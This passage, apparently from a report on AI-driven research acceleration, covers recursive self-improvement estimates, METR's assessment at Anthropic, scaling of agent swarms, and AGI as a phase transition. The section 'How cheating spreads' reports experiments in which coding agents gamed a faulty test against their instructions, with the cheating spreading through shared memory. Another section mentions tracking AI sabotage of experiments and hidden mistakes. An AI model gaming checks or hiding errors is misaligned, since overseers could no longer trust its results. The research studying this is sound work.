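Human labour could be a bottleneck too. If people have to do a tenth of the work in each project, even infinitely fast AI could make research at most ten times as fast. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit rises to 100 times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways for AI to improve. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research from the same computers, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A company that improved efficiency alone would eventually be held up by the tasks that still needed its human staff. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those would stop AI-driven progress first.

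Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research in general, from cancer treatment to software design. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. AI research is unusual because so much of it is writing and running code, which AI already does well.

AI may also help with only some parts of its own development. Suppose preparing data and training a model each account for half the cost of development. If AI made training almost free but couldn't improve data preparation, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can cheaply check whether a change worked, as when making existing models run faster. New model designs are harder to test. Some parts also have little room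 to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

The loop could even accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Because of the evaluation problem, AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at management or medicine. Systems might then remain well short of ASI despite the faster research.

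### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is a strong claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. Among other objections, he says that ideas are getting harder to find, that bottlenecks can slow research, that computers face physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only modest gains.

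Estimates of r already account for how hard new ideas are to find. If each improvement makes later ones harder to find, r is lower, but it can still be above 1. The objection that ideas get harder to find would be decisive if r were clearly below 1, but current estimates fall on both sides of 1.

The argument from modest gains is weaker, because whether gains look modest depends on the scale used to measure them. Computer chess ratings, for example, have risen roughly steadily while computing power grew exponentially, which can look like slow progress. But each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much research effort a gain in capability adds. Changing the scale changes the number of units in the gain and the effort each unit adds, but not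 the total effort added.

Bottlenecks and physical limits are better reasons to doubt that acceleration could last. Defenders can reply that a bottleneck matters only until someone removes it, and that physical limits are far above current computers. Davidson and Houlden's model of an intelligence explosion includes the distance to the limits of software. But to keep progress accelerating for decades, AI research done by AI would have to overcome every important bottleneck in turn, and nobody has shown that it would.

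This growth could change what AI can do within a few years. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, software would become about 1,000 times as good in just over three years. Growth could then slow sharply, as Thorstad would expect, after AI had far surpassed human level.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Theory can't determine how strong the loop is now, so outside researchers have begun to study it inside AI companies. The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and internal use of AI. METR took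 no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

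The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. Across the methods METR tried, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

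A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period. A useful tool could also double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, researchers would need to find that progress kept speeding up after allowing for growth in staff and computing power.

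Other researchers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence involved. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

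METR's access gave the public a more accurate picture of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

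### Measuring automation better

Companies have more direct evidence of automation than capability scores, but it is easy to misread. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which does not mean that research became eight times as fast. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work takes as long as before, even instant coding only doubles the speed of research.

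In July, METR (2026) showed that the eightfold increase in code could have two very different causes. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast while extra code added little, so researchers moved most of their time to other work. Or AI might have made coding only moderately faster while extra code was very valuable, so researchers chose to write much more of it. Both would produce the same amount of code, so the increase alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

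Surveys of staff have other problems. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its broad questions and the way it framed them. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose tracking 14 metrics together, so that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. These are the most relevant to whether the loop is getting stronger:

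| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve the results | The answer depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | Progress may come from more staff or more experiments |
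| How researchers spend their time | Which work has moved to AI | Time saved does not show how much progress it brings |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether more of it is running AI researchers | Wasteful use looks the same as productive use |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also rises if a company simply trains larger models |

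Some of these figures are already changing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They had treated that share as small when estimating r. If it is now large, research effort is growing faster than they assumed, and the same rate of algorithmic progress implies a lower r.

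The other metrics mostly concern whether people can still supervise the research. They include how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide mistakes, and how many errors get past human reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive figures confidentially with governments or auditors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish some of these measurements, such as staff productivity and how much their researchers use AI agents. But as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes, neither company has said at what level it would limit automation.

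### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that most expected rapid progress after human-level AI to take decades rather than months. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, and a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth in global technology in the same period.

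AI Impacts asked researchers about a longer period in its 2022 survey. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance that technological progress would dramatically speed up. The median respondent also gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

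Both surveys defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is far above the median person's ability, so by the start of the 30 years, much of the progress from AGI to ASI would already have happened. The respondents also answered before AI agents were doing a substantial share of research at leading companies. By 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

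## Whether many human-level systems together can exceed one

Suppose individual models stop improving once they reach human level, but chips and software keep getting more efficient. Companies could then run more and more copies of the same model. Working together, these copies might surpass any human organisation, even though no single copy surpassed a person.

### How many copies could run

If a company can run 1,000 copies of a human-level system and effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it can run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten years of this growth could turn each original copy into more copies than there are people.

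MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the "AI population" could grow even faster, about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying two annual changes. The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls tenfold, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. In late 2022, for example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

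The estimate assumes that both trends continue until AI does as much research as people do. It also assumes that companies use all the extra computing power to run more copies, rather than to run smarter models or let each copy think for longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second assumption makes the estimate too low, because companies would choose whichever use was most productive. But if models had stopped improving, companies would have no smarter ones to run.

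The tenfold fall in costs is less certain than it looks, partly because prices also fall when companies compete harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model, but in a footnote they say that halving this cost takes about four times the effective training compute. On that rule, tenfold growth in effective training compute would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and the population would grow 7.9-fold.

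They also describe a conservative scenario in which power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not speed up its own development. In that scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. The table treats that effort as a number of copies.

| Assumption | Growth each year | Copies after five years, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario | 5-fold | 3.1 million |
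| Their main calculation with the footnote's rule | 7.9-fold | 31 million |
| Current growth in effective compute | 10-fold | 100 million |
| Their main estimate | 25-fold | 9.8 billion |

Human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year, so even the slowest of these rates would soon produce a very large artificial workforce. It is harder to estimate how much that workforce could achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that twice as many copies do twice as much research, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

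### How a group could exceed its members

Copies can try many approaches at once. If one attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one solution. Someone still has to recognise the solution, so this works best for proofs and programs that a computer can check.

Copies can also specialise. A single copy may be unable to keep a whole project in its working memory, but each can concentrate on one part. If specialisation lets a group do the same work with less computing power, the group can use the freed computing power to run more copies, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, noting that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. In today's AI groups, though, the specialists are often one general model with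 different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

A shared memory lets copies of a system avoid repeating each other's work. When one copy records a result or a failed approach, all the others can read it immediately.

Fast communication could also reduce the number of management layers. If each manager can supervise ten workers, an organisation with 100,000 workers needs five layers of managers. If each AI manager can supervise 1,000, two layers are enough. If each layer loses a tenth of the relevant information it passes up, the top manager receives 59 per cent of the information through five layers but 81 per cent through two. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

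### A market with no manager

A group may not need a manager at all. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market in which AI agents compete for the right to work on a task. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has instructions that describe when it should act. It compares them with the current state of the task and enters the auction if they match.
2. The agent with the highest bid wins and takes the next step.
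3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward that the task gives for its step.
4. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes slightly altered copies of the richest.

An agent can earn money without finishing a task if it leaves the task in a state that another agent will pay to take over. Payments pass back along the chain of steps that led to a success, so the system does not need a manager to decide who deserves credit.

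All the agents ran on the same unchanged model, so any gains came from better instructions and organisation. In one test, Qi and colleagues gave agents built on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, separate roles as planners, executors and verifiers, and limited their answers to about 128 tokens. The group's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run, above the 51.9 per cent that the same model scored alone without the token limit. The group's average run reached only 43.9 per cent, below the single model's score.

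The group did better on questions about company accounts, averaging 52.5 per cent compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with access to every tool. The group's average fell to 48 per cent without auctions, to 33.5 per cent when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26 per cent when it stopped replacing failed ones. Improving the instructions by trial and error seems to have mattered more than the auctions.

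These results support the idea that a group can improve while its underlying model stays the same. However, Qi and colleagues note that changing only the instructions may not be enough for tasks that require new skills.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Extra copies cannot speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the largest possible gain:

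speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Here s is the share of the job that must be done in sequence, and N is the number of copies. If s is a tenth, 10 copies make the job 5.3 times as fast and 100 copies make it 9.2 times as fast. No number of copies can make it more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth takes as long as before. Running each copy faster would shorten that part too.

Real projects usually contain many chains of dependent steps. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. In the simulations, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of work. The group still cannot finish the task in less time than the slowest chain takes.

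Experiments with language models show the same dependence on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents that coordinate among themselves, and a mixture. It tests 260 configurations on six benchmarks, keeping tools, instructions and computing power the same. Summarising an earlier round of 180 configurations, Kim and Liu (2026) report that coordination greatly improved performance on tasks that divide into parallel parts but worsened it on sequential ones. Their model could predict the best arrangement for 87 per cent of new tasks from the tasks' features.

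The classification of finite simple groups illustrates both the limits and the potential of parallel work. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

The Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, an AI system that translated four theorems into code for the proof checker Lean between January and August 2026. The code for the last theorem contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before it had 458. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could have made the work up to 66 times as fast, but running independent tasks in parallel made it only 4.2 times as fast. FormaTheoria made changes that could affect the whole project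 one at a time to avoid conflicts, which may explain part of the gap.

In October, the company Axiom finished formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that one argument in the published proof was flawed and that the formalization used a different route. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

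No human organisation had managed this, and a team of 15 people had needed six years for just one of the theorems involved. But the project suited a group of agents unusually well. Mathematicians had already found the proof, and the agents started from a plan. Lean also checked every step, so one agent's mistake could not undermine another's work unnoticed. If 50 agents worked throughout, they did 1,200 agent-days of work, or more than three years' work for one agent. The size of the group may therefore explain how the agents finished so quickly better than it explains how they managed something so difficult.

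### More agents, smaller gains

Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) also treats speed as the main benefit of large groups of agents. According to the summary in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a group of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent with the same performance. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time.

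Ord finds that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens from a single agent. If that multiple is written as 10^λ, λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. It plays the same role as the λ in models of AI research, which measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If the pattern held at any scale, growing from 1,000 copies to 100 million would be worth 243 to 3,125 times as much work from each copy, rather than 100,000 times. That is still an enormous gain, although the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

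In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that gains in this ability may stop altogether. At OpenAI, for example, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about collective intelligence, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could produce the same result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may be a counterexample, because many people attribute it to a large group of agents. To find out, someone would have to test whether a few agents with more time could have found the same proof.

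Coordination overhead can even make a larger group perform worse than a smaller one. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers had agents built on the same model work on a task one after another. Each added agent helped less, and beyond some point performance fell. Long inputs did not fully explain the decline, which came from coordination overhead. The best number of agents depended on the task, and groups worked well only when the underlying model was capable.

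Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, a standard statistical formula gives the number of independent opinions that N copies are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, 100 copies are worth 9.2 independent opinions, and adding more copies can never raise that above ten. The formula is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the sequential share s, so a small overlap in errors can limit a group's judgement as much as a small sequential step limits its speed.

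*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating this limit before building a large group, by running a small pilot to measure how many agents contribute independent evidence. A parameter β then indicates whether more agents would continue to help (β is positive) or the group would reach a hard ceiling (β is close to zero).

Using more varied agents can delay the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds diminishing returns from adding agents to either uniform or mixed groups, but mixed groups keep improving for longer. Only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped. A company that copied its best model 100 million times would have little variety in its agents' reasoning, correct or not.

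Large numbers may also fail to make up for lower ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the other side, and tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on them.

An AGI only has to match the median person, while an ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually everything. This gap is a problem for the idea that AGI systems could become an ASI by working together. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, each running far faster than a person, would close it. They are probably right about work that divides into parts a computer can check, especially as the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. They are less convincing about work that depends on a rare insight or good judgement, where copies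 could share a blind spot and nobody could quickly tell which of their answers was best.

### How cheating spreads

A group can also spread bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first, agents wrote programs for problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Other agents cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, even though their instructions forbade this.

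In Vaid's experiment, only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of accepted and rejected code. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, although the record was still empty and the agents could not yet influence each other. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44 per cent).

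Cheating spread once agents could see each other's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Agents also went on to cheat on new tasks.

This makes large groups riskier than their individual members. If 7 per cent of agents cheat without an example to follow, a team of 16 has a 69 per cent chance of containing at least one agent that cheats, and a group of 256 is almost certain to contain several. Cheating spreads to other agents through the shared memory that makes the group efficient, and rejecting cheated work gave little protection in Vaid's experiments. Developers might do better to keep rejected work out of the shared memory, but agents would then be more likely to repeat each other's failures.

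### If only the cost keeps falling

Even if individual models and groups of models stopped improving, falling costs would still bring Cognitive Industrialization. Genewein and colleagues expect buyers to switch easily between suppliers of automated cognitive work, as they do with many factory-made goods.

In their projection, costs fall fourfold a year, so a $1 billion workload would cost about $244,000 after six years and $954 after ten.

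Prices have fallen faster recently. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and 13-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from price competition, which cannot continue once companies have given up their profit margins.

Small changes in how fast costs fall make a large difference over a decade. If costs halved each year, the $1 billion workload would still cost almost $1 million after ten years. If only chips improved and software became no more efficient, the workload would cost about $17 million. Efficiency might plateau along with capability, since the same researchers work on both.

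The projection would also matter less if useful work required ever larger models, which is most likely where people compete. OpenAI's systems, for example, have found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user control of a computer, and have drafted patches for them. As such searches become cheaper, attackers can run more of them and defenders have to do the same, so total spending on security could rise. Companies might also use most of their new computing power for AI research or simulations, leaving less for customers.

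None of this would prevent large social changes. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $100 and the person earns $30, few employers would switch. But if the cost fell fourfold a year, that hour would cost $25 after one year and about 10 cents after five. So even years after a system stopped improving, falling costs could let it replace workers or give a small firm abilities that only a large one can afford today.

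Falling AI costs would affect jobs unevenly, because many jobs would still include tasks that AI could not do. Those tasks would limit how much people could produce, however cheap AI became. Employers would then have a strong reason to automate them, and workers who could do them might be able to demand higher pay until then.

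## What it means to call AGI a phase transition

Calling AGI a phase transition suggests that machine ability could rise gradually and still change science, business or government suddenly. Physicists use the term for cases where a small change in temperature transforms a whole substance. Similarly, the price of an hour of AI work can fall steadily for years without affecting a particular worker, then drop below that worker's wage within a few months.

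### How water changes phase

A kilogram of ice heated at normal air pressure warms steadily to 0°C and then stays at that temperature while it melts. Melting takes about 334 kilojoules, enough to warm the resulting water by 80°C. The molecules are the same, but ice holds its shape and water flows. At 100°C the water boils, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the water.

Temperature is the quantity that changes gradually here, and density is one of the properties that reveal the new phase. Melting and boiling are abrupt transitions at normal pressure because density jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. Abrupt transitions can also come late. Very pure, still water can remain liquid well below 0°C and then freeze almost at once when disturbed.

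Boiling becomes less abrupt as the pressure rises. At about 85 atmospheres, water boils at 300°C, and the liquid is only about 15 times as dense as the steam. At the critical point, 218 atmospheres and 374°C, the two densities become equal, so the transition is continuous, meaning that density doesn't jump. At higher pressures, heating turns a dense fluid into a thin one without a phase transition.

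Liquid water and steam are very different, but whether water crosses a sharp boundary as it becomes steam depends on how its temperature and pressure change along the way. Similarly, a world transformed by AI could look nothing like today's even if nobody could identify a moment when it changed.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AGI a phase transition within a longer continuum claims three things: that ability rises continuously, that its effects change in kind near some level of ability, and that more such changes follow. Each claim can be true without the others.

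Ability can rise continuously without any sudden effect. Weather forecasts, for example, have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, and their benefits have grown as gradually. A jump in ability can also change the effects in kind, as it did when nuclear weapons replaced chemical explosives.

A sudden change at AGI might also be the last. AI could plateau soon afterwards, or keep improving without crossing another threshold, much as steam remains a gas when heated from 200°C to 1,000°C. Or AGI might change little when it arrives, and the first sudden change might come later, when large groups of AI systems learn to work together.

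Genewein and colleagues support the claim of continuity mainly for an ideal case. They note that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but that real systems may progress unevenly. They think that if AI progress keeps accelerating, "a series of transformative societal changes" may describe the future better than a single step change. Some of those changes could come from falling prices, without any gain in AI's abilities.

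Forecasts can also be confusing because they date different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it starts to transform society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AI's abilities could change suddenly while society changes slowly, and the reverse could happen if many organisations adopted an old capability at once.

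### Who uses the phrase

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) starts from the continuum of general intelligence and refers to "the regime beyond AGI". A regime is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in a characteristic way, and it need not have a sharp border. In the longer report, Genewein and colleagues call ASI "a clear step change" above AGI. That step results from where they set the two definitions and is not a prediction that ability will jump.

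Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg had already used the phrase in their 1987 paper, *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They predicted that large AI systems would suddenly turn from disjointed parts into coherent structures once enough connections linked the parts. Random networks show this effect. If each part of a very large network has 0.9 links on average, even the largest connected cluster contains almost none of the network. With 1.1 links it contains about 18 per cent, and with 1.5 links about 58 per cent. Physicists call this a continuous transition. Here the gradual quantity is the number of links, and the property that changes is the size of the largest cluster.

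*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and described the sudden improvement as a phase transition. The paper applied the term to individual skills such as arithmetic, not to AGI or society.

Other writers use similar terms more loosely. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* predicts a "technological phase shift" with no precedent except perhaps language, which describes the size of the change but not its cause. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, compare AI with the major transitions of life on Earth, such as the evolution of multicellular organisms. They suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. In this comparison, the transition is a change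 in organisation, and it has a series of historical precedents, though some of those took hundreds of millions of years.

### How steady gains produce sharp effects

Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9 per cent per step it finishes 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer jobs.

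| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An employer's decision to use the system can change more sharply than the system's success rate. Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to the employer and a failed one costs $300 to put right. The employer breaks even at a success rate of 75 per cent. At 37 per cent it loses about $150 per job, and at 90 per cent it gains $60. An employer that knew these figures would go from never using the system to using it every time once the success rate passed 75 per cent.

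How sudden this looks depends on how fast errors fall. The success rate on a long job rises from 10 to 90 per cent when the error rate per step falls about 22-fold. If errors halve every six months, this rise takes a little over two years, whether the job has 100 steps or 10,000. That is quick for most institutions, but people watching the error rate could anticipate it.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never recovers from one. A system that learned to catch and fix nine in ten of its own mistakes would go from 99 to 99.9 per cent, so one new skill could suddenly improve its performance in many jobs. Counting steps also misses problems with the work as a whole. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes Ethan Mollick's experience with projects using Claude Fable 5.2. In one, the critics, fact-checkers and judges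 found errors and proposed fixes but did not assess the project's overall length, repetition or appeal, so Mollick had to.

Jobs also differ in how long they take and how much a failure costs, so employers would reach their break-even points at different times. The share of jobs done by AI could therefore rise smoothly across the whole economy even if nearly every job passed from people to AI abruptly.

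### Whether emergent abilities were real

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about language models. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method had produced the jump.

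An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right to earn any credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 per cent, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 33 per cent, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 77 per cent. With credit for each correct digit, the same models would score 50, 80 and 95 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly under a score that gave partial credit. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. The team also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh score.

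Their result is good evidence that the underlying skill often improves continuously. The jump is still important because the harsh score is what matters in many jobs. Software with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with only four of five digits correct is of little use.

Some jumps in performance remain even under continuous scores. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that language models become much better at using earlier text during a short period early in training, as circuits that copy and continue patterns form. The change appears as a bump in the otherwise smooth curve of prediction loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a certain value, even under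 continuous scores. Models can therefore undergo real internal transitions, but these concern particular skills, and nobody has shown that one occurs at human-level general ability.

### Coordination thresholds

Reliability explains sharp changes within a job. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) look for such changes in how firms organise. In a summary of the work, Imas says AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". Part of the explanation, on this account, is that economists have studied the solo agent when they should study competing organisations.

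Their model separates competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is agents' ability to work together. The economic outcome depends on whether AI becomes supercompetent (better than people at all productive work), supercooperative (able to raise output per agent without limit as firms grow) or both. They use the term ASI only for AI that is both.

Coordination matters because it limits the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Imas and colleagues conclude that AI past a certain threshold could remove this limit.

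A simplified example, much cruder than their model, shows how. Let a firm have n agents, and write its output per agent as

a · n^(−d) − F/n.

Here a is each agent's skill, d is how quickly coordination problems reduce output as the firm grows, and F is a fixed cost that all the agents share. A larger firm spreads the fixed cost over more agents but coordinates less well. The table gives the best firm size if F equals the output of ten agents working alone, and the number of firms in an industry that employs 10,000 agents.

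| Output each agent loses to coordination when the firm doubles | Best firm size | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 170 agents | 60 |
| 3.4% | 260 agents | 38 |
| 0.7% | 1,070 agents | 9 |
| 0.07% | 10,100 agents | 1 |

Once the loss reaches zero, only demand or the law can stop one firm from taking over the industry. Doubling every agent's skill would double output, but if the fixed cost doubled too, the best size for a firm would stay the same. Agents could therefore keep getting more skilled for years while the structure of the industry hardly changed, and a modest improvement in coordination could then transform it.

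This fits the order Imas expects, with wages likely to change before employment or market structure. EconoTimes gives a similar account, in which better task performance changes wages and prices gradually, while crossing the coordination threshold could abruptly change employment, wages and market concentration.

The threshold may still be far off. Toby Ord found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as having one agent do three to five times as much work. This implies that each agent loses 19 to 30 per cent of its value when a group doubles, which is several times the largest loss in the table. However, Ord measured groups working on a single problem, and a firm can give its agents thousands of separate ones. According to Imas, most benchmarks do not yet track coordination, so AI could approach the threshold without the usual capability charts showing it.

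### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that the later stages set the pace of economic change. Organisations have to find out where a system fails, retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators, and better models do little to speed up these steps.

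Their example is the electric factory. Early adopters replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which let them place machines wherever the work required. This took about forty years.

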